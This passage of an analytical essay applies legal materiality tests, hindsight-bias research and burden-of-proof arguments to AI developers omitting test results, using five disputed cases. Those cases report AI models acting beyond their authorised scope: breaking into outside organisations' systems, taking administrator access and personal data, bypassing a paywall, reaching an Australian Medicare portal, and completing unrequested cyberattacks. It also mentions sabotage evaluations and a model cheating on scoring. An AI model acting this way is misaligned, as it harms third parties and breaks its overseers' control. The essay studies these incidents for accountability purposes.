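| Starting estimate of 11% | 11% | 37% | 52% |
| Starting estimate of 20% | 20% | 54% | 85% |
| Safe models test positive 30% of the time, not 15% | 10% | 21% | 21% |
| Holding points spread evenly from 5% to 40% | 10% | 34% | 80% |
| As many people between 5% and 10% as between 10% and 20%, and so on up to 60% | 10% | 34% | 69% |

Raising the starting estimate from 10% to 11% changes the omission from immaterial to material on a more-likely-than-not standard. No developer can estimate a new model's danger to within a percentage point, so this standard would often decide fault almost by chance. A reasonable-probability standard works better because 48% and 52% get the same answer, but some cases are still hard. With a starting estimate of 3%, about one reasonable person in seven would have changed course. The Court said in *Strickland* that "some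 conceivable effect" is not enough, and people could fairly disagree about whether a 14% chance is more than that.

The last row of the table shows that the result depends on what "evenly" means. Many people think about danger in ratios, so that moving from 5% to 10% feels as large as moving from 10% to 20%. If holding points are spread evenly in that sense, more of them are low, and the share who would have held rises from 48% to 69%. Neither spread is obviously neutral, so investigators should try several plausible ones and be wary of a conclusion that depends on one of them.

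The estimate also depends on how many people had to approve the release. If three reasonable people each had a veto, and their holding points were unrelated, the chance that at least one would have stopped the release after seeing the result is about 86%, compared with 48% if the chief executive decided alone.

### The options besides release and holding back

So far we have assumed that the only alternative to releasing the model is to hold it back, and this assumption affects the answer more than any row in the table. Suppose the model could also be released with the safeguards from the earlier calculation, which add a loss of 12 and prevent four-fifths of the harm. The safeguards are not worth adding at a 10% chance of danger, but at 34% they cut the expected loss from 34 to about 19, so people with holding points below 19% would hold the model back and everyone else would add the safeguards.

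Every reasonable decision-maker who would have released the model unchanged without the missing result would therefore have acted differently with it. The share who would have acted differently rises from 48% to 100%, although the evidence and the holding points are the same. Any cost for the safeguards between about 8 and 27 gives the same answer. Below 8, a reasonable developer would have added them even without the missing result, and above 27 they would not be worth adding even with it.

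A critic who says that the developer should have chosen another option must show that the option existed at the time. A filter invented six months after the release was not available to the people who approved the release, and a month's delay is a real option only if someone could have used the month to learn or fix something.

### Adding up several omissions

In the earlier case of two omitted positive results from independent tests, the results together raised the chance of danger to about 71%. That is above every holding point in the range from 5% to 60%, so everyone who would have released the model without the results would have held it back after seeing both. But if investigators ask separately whether each result would more likely than not have changed the decision, they get a 48% chance both times and find neither result material.

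The U.S. Supreme Court avoided this problem in *Kyles* by judging the undisclosed evidence together, after first weighing each item separately. Kyles had to show that the missing evidence put the whole case in a different light, but not that the remaining evidence was too weak to convict him. By the same reasoning, a developer cannot answer a charge of omission by pointing out that the tests it reported were enough to justify a release.

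The Court also made the prosecution responsible for estimating the net effect of all the undisclosed evidence, because only the prosecution can know what it has not disclosed. This includes finding out what the police know, and good faith does not excuse a failure to do so. The equivalent at an AI company would be a named person who asks every evaluation team for its unreported results before the release decision. Without such a person, three teams could each leave out one moderately worrying score, and nobody would know about all three.

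Two positive results are weaker evidence when the tests are related. Suppose that one test repeats the other's result half the time, perhaps because both use the same questions, and is independent the rest of the time. Of a thousand models, about 60 dangerous ones and 78 safe ones would then test positive on both, so two positives would raise the chance of danger to 43% instead of 71%. At that probability, about 67% of reasonable people would change course.

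In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps and tracked 22 of them. On 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with AI. If these were 21 independent successes, they would be overwhelming evidence that AI helped. But the same people attempted all the tasks, and nobody could complete a late step without the ones before it, so a few capable participants in one group could put it ahead on many steps. The researchers used a method that accounts for the order of the steps and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. This is decent evidence of some benefit, though much weaker than the raw count suggests.

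A fair total also includes omitted results that were reassuring. If the developer in the example release had left out one positive and one negative result from independent tests, the two together would raise the chance of danger only to about 15%, and about 11% of reasonable decision-makers would have decided differently. A critic who found the positive result first could easily overstate how much the omissions mattered.

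### How hindsight distorts the estimate

Most people look for omitted results after something has gone wrong, when they already know the outcome. In *Strickland*, the U.S. Supreme Court told judges to make every effort to eliminate the effects of hindsight. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested how well people can do this.

Researchers asked 76 Stanford undergraduates to consider a city that had built a drawbridge over a river. In winter, ice or loose boats could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood unless an operator raised it. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the researchers told the students that the city should hire the operator only if the chance of a flood in any year was above 10%. All the students listened to a recording of about half an hour with the same six witnesses. One group heard it as a planning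 meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard it as a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery, and decided whether the city should have hired one.

Only 6 of the 25 students at the planning meeting (24%), who didn't know about the flood, would have hired the operator. Of the 51 at the trial, who did know, 29 (57%) held the city liable for not doing so. The judge warned about half of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to think of other ways events could have turned out. The warning made almost no difference, with 56% of those who heard it finding against the city, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

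The experiment was small, and the students did not discuss the case as a jury would. A trial may also make people more inclined to blame someone, whatever they know. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the planning group could have been wrong, since people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. Such an error would matter more for deciding how careful cities should be than for deciding whether this city was at fault, because the law judges people by what seemed reasonable beforehand.

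The distortion could well be larger for AI releases. The researchers gave everyone the same 10% cut-off, so the students could disagree only about the probability. After an AI disaster, investigators might also lower the holding point they consider reasonable and think that the right safeguard had been obvious. Even if hindsight changes only the probability, raising the starting estimate in the example release from 10% to 20%, the share of reasonable people who would have changed course rises from 48% to 85%, with no new evidence about what anyone knew.

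Professional training doesn't eliminate hindsight bias. Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) found it in judges' assessments of negligence, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. *Hindsight bias and law*, a systematic review, lists five areas of law that the bias affects, including patents and medical malpractice.

Some evidence suggests that a better warning can help. Conklin (2022), in *Mitigating Hindsight Bias*, tested a prompt that jurors received before they heard any evidence, and JD Supra reports that it reduced the bias significantly. Kamin and Rachlinski's judge also gave part of the warning before the witnesses spoke, so timing alone can't explain why one prompt worked and the other failed. Investigators should use a warning because it takes almost no effort, but they shouldn't rely on it.

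People who expect to be judged unfairly also change what they do. In *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, Bigus and Georgiou show mathematically that auditors who foresee hindsight bias in judges will probably put in too much effort, and that capping their liability or penalising only gross negligence generally doesn't fix this. Extra effort on safety might be welcome at an AI company, but it could equally go into over-reporting of the kind seen in patent law.

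### Records, written rules and panels

Before the release, staff can write down what they know, how dangerous they think the model is and why they are approving it. Investigators would then have far less to reconstruct. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, recommends similar records for experiments on digital products. Its authors agree that companies should record the purpose and interpretation of each experiment, including inconclusive and abandoned ones. Otherwise a company's files tend to preserve successes and memorable failures.

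Opinions differ on how much structure to require in pre-release records. Some want people to state hypotheses and expected mechanisms before every test, while others think this produces false precision and careless answers from annoyed colleagues. Someone with no idea of the "probability of serious danger" will still enter a number if a form asks for one. People who expect lawyers to read their notes may also write with the lawyers in mind. Despite these problems, a rough estimate made before the release is better evidence than a precise one made after a disaster. The most valuable entry is probably one that STREAM already asks for, a statement of which results would have changed the conclusion.

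A developer can go further and write down the decision rule itself beforehand, for example that it will not release a model above a certain score without extra safeguards. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds to be set before testing, easy to measure, and closely tied to a specific threat. Investigators can use such a rule to see when the developer itself planned to hold back a release, as recorded before anyone knew which side the rule would help.

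In *Strickland* the Supreme Court refused to write detailed rules for defence lawyers, because no set of rules could cover the variety of situations they face, and because lawyers might follow the rules and neglect the client. AI testing has the same difficulty. Unless its drafters had foreseen how much the model would cheat, a rule to hold back any model with a time horizon above 40 hours would have allowed the release of GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's standard scoring and blocked it under either of the other scoring methods. A developer that writes its own rule can also set the threshold high enough for its model to pass easily. Investigators should treat a written rule as strong evidence of what the developer thought reasonable, but still ask whether a careful outsider would agree.

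Another remedy is to give the file to a panel that doesn't know what happened next. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a legal version, in which the jury would decide whether the defendant was careless before learning about the accident. But people rarely hold a trial when nothing has gone wrong, so the jury would guess that something had. A panel reviewing an AI release would guess this even sooner if the model had been in the news. An investigator could make guessing harder by removing names and mixing the file with others from releases that caused no trouble.

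Wittlin, in *Hindsight Evidence*, raises a deeper objection, that a bad outcome can be evidence of a bad decision. Suppose a panel can't tell from the file whether a careful developer would have put the probability of danger at 10% or 40%, and thinks the two equally likely. If the model then proves dangerous, that outcome was four times as likely under the higher figure, so the panel should now be 80% confident in that figure. A panel that never learns the outcome loses this information. The panel could instead record its judgement before learning the outcome, then explain any change. Readers could then see how much hindsight changed the verdict and decide whether the explanation justified the change.

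### Who has to prove what would have happened

The estimate may still be very wide even after this work. In the example release, if investigators can only narrow the starting estimate to between 3% and 20%, the share of reasonable people who would have decided differently could be anywhere from 14% to 85%. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, because that range is too wide for a critic to show that the decision would probably have been different, or for a developer to show that it would probably have been the same.

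The burden of proof should fall on whoever withheld the result. The developer controls the records, and a rule that made critics prove their case would reward it for keeping none. The reasoning in *Strickland* supports this, although the Court generally made prisoners prove that their lawyers' mistakes had mattered. It did so partly because the government can't prevent a defence lawyer's mistakes, whereas a developer can prevent its own omissions. The Court also presumed harm where a conflict of interest had affected the lawyer's work, partly because the effect of divided loyalty is so hard to measure. Staff who leave out an awkward result often have a similar conflict, because they have a stake in the launch.

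If developers bear the burden of proof, an honest developer may be unable to prove that a harmless omission was harmless. Reasonable people differ so widely about AI that almost no developer could show that all of them would have made the same decision, and staff would protect themselves by reporting everything. Developers should therefore be able to meet the burden with ordinary evidence, such as a note from before the release explaining why the team distrusted the test. The burden should apply only to results that staff had reason to think were relevant, and a developer that fails to meet it in a close case should face a mild penalty.

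This rule would also favour a developer that never ran the test, since it would have no withheld result and so nothing to prove. If withholding results puts companies at a disadvantage but not testing doesn't, some will test less. Regulators that shift the burden of proof would therefore also need to require certain tests, or to penalise developers for skipping a test that was clearly worth running given what was known beforehand.

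## Five disputed omissions judged by each test

In the example release, everyone can see the missing result and how strong it is. In real disputes, people usually disagree about whether a developer left anything out, who inside the company knew, and when. Any verdict is therefore conditional on the allegation being true, and even then the omission is material under some tests but not others. The five disputes concern OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In most of them, finding one missing date or document would settle more than further argument about the tests.

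### What OpenAI's directors heard about safety reviews

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board, to review models and features before release. In winter 2022 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the company's directors that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey.

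At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former safety employee Rosie Campbell testified that a version of GPT-4 went into use in India before the committee had reviewed it, though she did not think it posed a huge risk. The episode was one of the warning signs that led the directors to fire Altman briefly in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Musk's lawyers also contended that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one.

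The sworn evidence on GPT-4 Turbo is thin. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, raised the matter in a 52-page memo to the independent directors in 2023. In his deposition two years later (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), he said all the screenshots in that part of the memo came from Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. He had not spoken to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the committee, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

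Toner and another former director, Tasha McCauley, have first-hand knowledge of what Altman told the board, but the reported parts of their trial testimony concern his candour in general. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. McCauley said the directors had real doubts that they could trust what he told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Toner was more specific in 2024, when she said that Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the directors could therefore hardly know how well those processes worked.

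Altman told the jury that he was honest and disagreed with testimony portraying him as dishonest. In 2024 Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, answered Toner by citing an independent review of the firing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. The review found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety. That doesn't answer the allegation, because directors can fire a chief executive for other reasons and still have received false information about a safety review. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict doesn't settle the allegation either, because the lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. The committee's dated approvals and the minutes of the board meeting would probably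 settle it.

If Toner's account of the three enhancements is right, the false statement was probably material even under the decisive-difference test. Directors who knew that two features had no approval could have told Altman to wait for the committee, assuming the features were not already in use. The India claim is weaker under this test. If the directors could have learned of the launch only afterwards, they could not have stopped it, although they could have tightened the rules for the next release.

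The reasonable-decision-maker test is easier to meet. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as a paid expert for Musk's side. He said that, assuming the lawyers' account of GPT-4 Turbo was true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. OpenAI's lawyer objected that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology, and Schizer replied that he did not need to. He is right on this point, because a director without technical training cannot check a model personally and so depends on knowing whether the safety committee has approved it.

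The capacity-to-influence test gives the same answer, because the board oversaw the company and a claim of committee approval could influence the board. A list rule would have covered all three episodes if it had required management to report every release made without the committee's approval.

The directors eventually acted on their accumulated doubts by firing Altman. This suggests they took false assurances seriously, but it is only indirect evidence of what they would have done about a particular feature.

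### Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, in late March 2025 without a system card. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published one (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google also did not answer when asked whether the British or American government testing institutes had examined the model.

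No one disputes what information the public was not given. In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on major new models more powerful than existing ones. The reports were to include whatever results on dangerous capabilities Google could responsibly disclose. It made similar promises to the G7 countries later that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

Google's defence was in effect that the report was late. The wording Nolan and Kahn quote from the pledges sets no deadline, so Google could argue that a later report would satisfy the pledges. But a business that chooses a model in the first week can't use a report published after that. Earlier that year, OpenAI had similarly published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch.

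Under the decisive-difference test, the omission was immaterial to Google's release decision. By Google's account, its own staff had finished the tests before launch, so the missing card did not deprive them of any evidence. If some tests were in fact unfinished, the people approving the release also lacked evidence, which would be a much more serious problem. The dates on Google's internal test reports would show whether the tests were finished before launch.

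The omission was material under the reasonable-decision-maker test if the decision-maker is a customer or someone responsible for public safety. Such a person knew almost nothing else about the model's dangers, so nearly any detailed result would have changed the total mix of information. The report Google published later that spring still left out the comparison with human experts that Reed and colleagues had to add.

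Under the capacity-to-influence test, nothing omitted was material, because no public body had to approve the launch. At the Seoul summit, Google had also promised to share more detailed information with its home government. If American officials were using such information to make a decision about the model, the omission could be material. Under a list rule with a deadline, Google would have been at fault on launch day.

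A similar dispute arose in February 2026 over an update to the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google said the existing ones for Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, infers that the update was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If so, this was worse than the silence of 2025, because Google had pointed readers to a report about a different model.

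### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous safeguard

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking its own Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as High for cyberattacks. According to the group, that rating also required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives its developers or works against their intentions. California's SB 53 obliges large developers to follow their frameworks, so the group said OpenAI had also broken the law.

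OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. In the system card, it called the framework's wording ambiguous. It said the safeguards were needed only when High cyber ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Several critics found no ambiguity. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said OpenAI seemed to be blaming the wording instead of admitting it had not followed its plan.

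OpenAI was candid about much of the evidence. It admitted in the card that it monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, which would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal risks. It also said that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. It named one of these, TerminalBench, but gave neither the model's score nor the score that would have indicated autonomy. These figures are the omitted result here. The Safety Advisory Group presumably had them, since OpenAI's spokesperson cited both the proxy tests and the group's judgement.

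Other results in the card bear on the same question. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether the model could sabotage AI research when told to. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely on a model's inability to do harm. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one set from the security company Irregular, and Apollo found low rates of covert deception. A reasonable reader could answer the question either way, and would therefore want the missing figures.

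The importance of the missing autonomy results depends on which reading of the framework is correct. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI owed a further set of safeguards as soon as it treated the model as High, whatever an autonomy test showed. In that case the fault is a broken commitment, and the missing results are irrelevant. If OpenAI is right, autonomy alone determined whether the model needed those safeguards, so the lack of a robust autonomy test is a much bigger problem.

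The figures missing from the card are immaterial under the decisive-difference test because the decision-makers already had them. A robust test might have changed the decision, but none was available. The missing figures are material under the reasonable-decision-maker test. The capacity-to-influence test would apply only if OpenAI had kept the figures from an official with a decision to make, such as California's attorney general, whose office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

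A list rule should prevent arguments about importance, but this dispute was about what the list meant. xAI had a similar dispute in 2025. Its framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

Companies have a strong motive to read their rules this way. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Gallagher notes that no independent body settles such disputes before a release. Her article draws on the Midas Project's own tracking, so it is not a neutral account of this dispute.

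Records from before February would be the best evidence. If the Safety Advisory Group had already written that both conditions must hold, OpenAI's explanation is believable. If the group had assumed that a High rating was enough, the company changed its reading when the rule became inconvenient. After the Hugging Face attack in July, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented these safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). That is a fair question about July, but treating the attack as proof of what OpenAI should have concluded in February would be hindsight.

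### Anthropic's models in other organisations' systems

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident.

Anthropic gave more detail in its October IPO filing. *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (Hindustan Times, 2026), relaying Reuters' account, reports that four models had reached outside computers in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. An early version of one model gained administrator access to another organisation's system, changed its settings and obtained someone's personal data. Anthropic said a testing partner had left internet access on, against instructions.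 It found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight or coordinated with each other, and said it had notified everyone affected.

The incidents as a whole were announced in July, so Hindustan Times is wrong to describe them as previously undisclosed, though some details may have been new. According to the filing, Anthropic also delayed training a new model by more than a month, but it did so to protect the model's weights from theft, so the delay is not evidence of how it responded to the break-ins.

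Anthropic released two models between April and the July disclosure: Fable 5 in June and Claude Opus 5 in July. The June release matters more because Fable 5 shared a system card with Mythos 5, one of the models involved. Whether Anthropic withheld evidence depends on when it learned of each break-in. If its staff knew before June, they may have left real evidence of danger out of the release decision or the card. If they found out only in late July, they withheld nothing from the earlier decisions, although one can still ask why nobody had noticed.

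Part of the answer may lie with the testing partner. Under *Kyles*, prosecutors are responsible for what the police know. Similarly, a developer should have to ask its contractors about unexpected events before it approves a release. A session of up to 34 hours would normally leave plenty of records, and excusing a company because it hadn't read them would give companies a reason not to.

Even if Anthropic did know before June, that knowledge might not have changed the release of Fable 5, which already passed cybersecurity questions to an older model. Once it knew, Anthropic stopped certain pre-release cyber tests and paused some of its riskier training. Those steps changed how it developed models, and the reports don't mention it withdrawing a released one. On this evidence, the omission was probably immaterial to Fable 5's release under the decisive-difference test, though the answer is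 less certain for Opus 5.

A reasonable decision-maker would certainly have wanted this information. Most evaluations use artificial tasks, from which someone has to infer what a model might do to a real target, but here the targets were real. The information could also have influenced Anthropic's own decision-makers, so it meets the capacity-to-influence test if staff knew it and did not pass it on.

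A list rule could require developers to report any unauthorised access to an outside system during testing. Such a rule would catch all four incidents, but it needs careful limits. Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had got past a paywall without authorisation and read public, aggregate voter totals from the state of Georgia. A broad rule would treat that the same way as administrator access and the exposure of personal data, but a reasonable decision-maker would not.

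If Anthropic released a model while its cyber tests were suspended, the people approving the release would lack results they would normally have. Suspending the tests may well have been right, but the system card for any such model should list the affected tests.

### GPT-6 Astra and the British tests

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, with its strongest cyber functions restricted. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published results for a pre-release version. The tests were simulated, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. The Next Web reported that the model completed unrequested attacks on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

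The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If AISI ran both models the same number of times, it must have run each at least 48 times to get those rounded percentages. With 48 runs each, Astra would have completed such attacks 14 times and Sol three times, a difference of about three standard errors.

The finding appears to conflict with OpenAI's claim at launch that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but both can be true because completing an attack requires skill as well as a tendency to attack. Suppose Sol attempted attacks in 42% of runs and succeeded in 15% of those attempts, while Astra attempted them in 36.5% of runs and succeeded in 80% of those attempts. Sol would complete attacks in 6.3% of runs and Astra in 29.2%, so Astra would overstep less often but complete more attacks. A reader who saw only OpenAI's claim would not learn that Astra could do more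 damage.

Whether OpenAI omitted the finding depends on when it received AISI's figures and what its safety report for Astra included. If the report gave both rates, OpenAI left nothing out. If OpenAI had both rates and published only the favourable comparison, it told a half-truth about one of the main risks of the release. If AISI finished its analysis after 3 September, the result came too late for the release decision and bears only on whether to keep the model available. AISI tested a pre-release version, so it could have produced the figures before the decision, but that does not show that OpenAI had them.

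OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it overstepped its authorised scope, is some evidence for the decisive-difference test. A company that stopped one release on those grounds might have delayed another or added safeguards. But OpenAI's executives were under much more public pressure by then, and AISI had switched off filters that protected the released version of Astra. It would be useful to check whether OpenAI changed the terms of Astra's release after 28 September, though a company may be slower to withdraw a product than to delay one.

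In June, OpenAI's models gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported this to the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten weeks later and a week after it began releasing Astra on 3 September. The case against OpenAI depends on when its staff discovered the access and which model was responsible. If they knew before the release, the people deciding on Astra should have been told about it. Even if an earlier model was responsible, the incident was relevant to whether OpenAI could detect and contain its models' behaviour.

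Australia's government had to decide how to secure the portal and whether anyone's data was at risk. The information was clearly material to those decisions under the capacity-to-influence test. The government was not deciding whether to release Astra, so its ignorance could not have affected that decision directly. But a delay in telling the government once OpenAI knew would be a fault even if the release was reasonable.

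The British result and the Australian incident also support each other. A model exceeded its task in the British simulation, and models reached a real government system in the Australian incident. If OpenAI knew about both before the release, investigators should consider them together.

### The verdicts side by side

The table assumes that each central allegation is true.

| Omission and audience | Decisive-difference test | Reasonable-decision-maker test | Capacity-to-influence test | List rule | Fact that would settle it |
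|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing approval of two GPT-4 features; OpenAI's board | Probably material, if the features were not yet in use | Material | Material | Fault, if management had to report unapproved releases | The committee's dated approvals and the board's minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's system card; the public | Not material | Material | Not material | Fault, if the list set a deadline | When Google finished its tests |
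| Autonomy figures for GPT-5.3-Codex; the public | Not material | Material | Not material, unless an official needed them | Depends on the reading of the framework | How the Safety Advisory Group read the rule before February |
| Break-ins by Anthropic's models; its own decision-makers | Probably not material for Fable 5; uncertain for Opus 5 | Material | Material | Fault, if the list covered unauthorised access | When Anthropic learned of each break-in |
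| AISI's result on Astra; the public, and possibly OpenAI's decision-makers | Uncertain | Material | Material only for OpenAI's decision-makers | Fault, if the list covered outside results available at release | When OpenAI received the figures and what it published |

Every omission is material under the reasonable-decision-maker test, partly because people rarely start a public dispute over a trivial result. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how well the test excludes trivial results, though the Georgia voter totals suggest that it can.

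None of the five omissions can be firmly judged material under the decisive-difference test. The results are clearest for Gemini and GPT-5.3-Codex, where the developer's own staff apparently had the information that the public lacked. The capacity-to-influence test makes the same distinction between insiders and the public. Under either test, a developer that keeps its decision-makers fully informed commits no material omission, even if it tells everyone else nothing.

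The list rule works best for Gemini, because anyone could see that the card was missing, and worst for GPT-5.3-Codex, because the company wrote the rule and was the first to interpret it.

Most of the facts in the last column are in company records, but outsiders may also hold some of them. Microsoft took part in the committee that reviewed GPT-4, Anthropic's testing partner may have its own logs, and AISI knows when it sent its figures to OpenAI. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex, the evidence would probably have to come from the developers.
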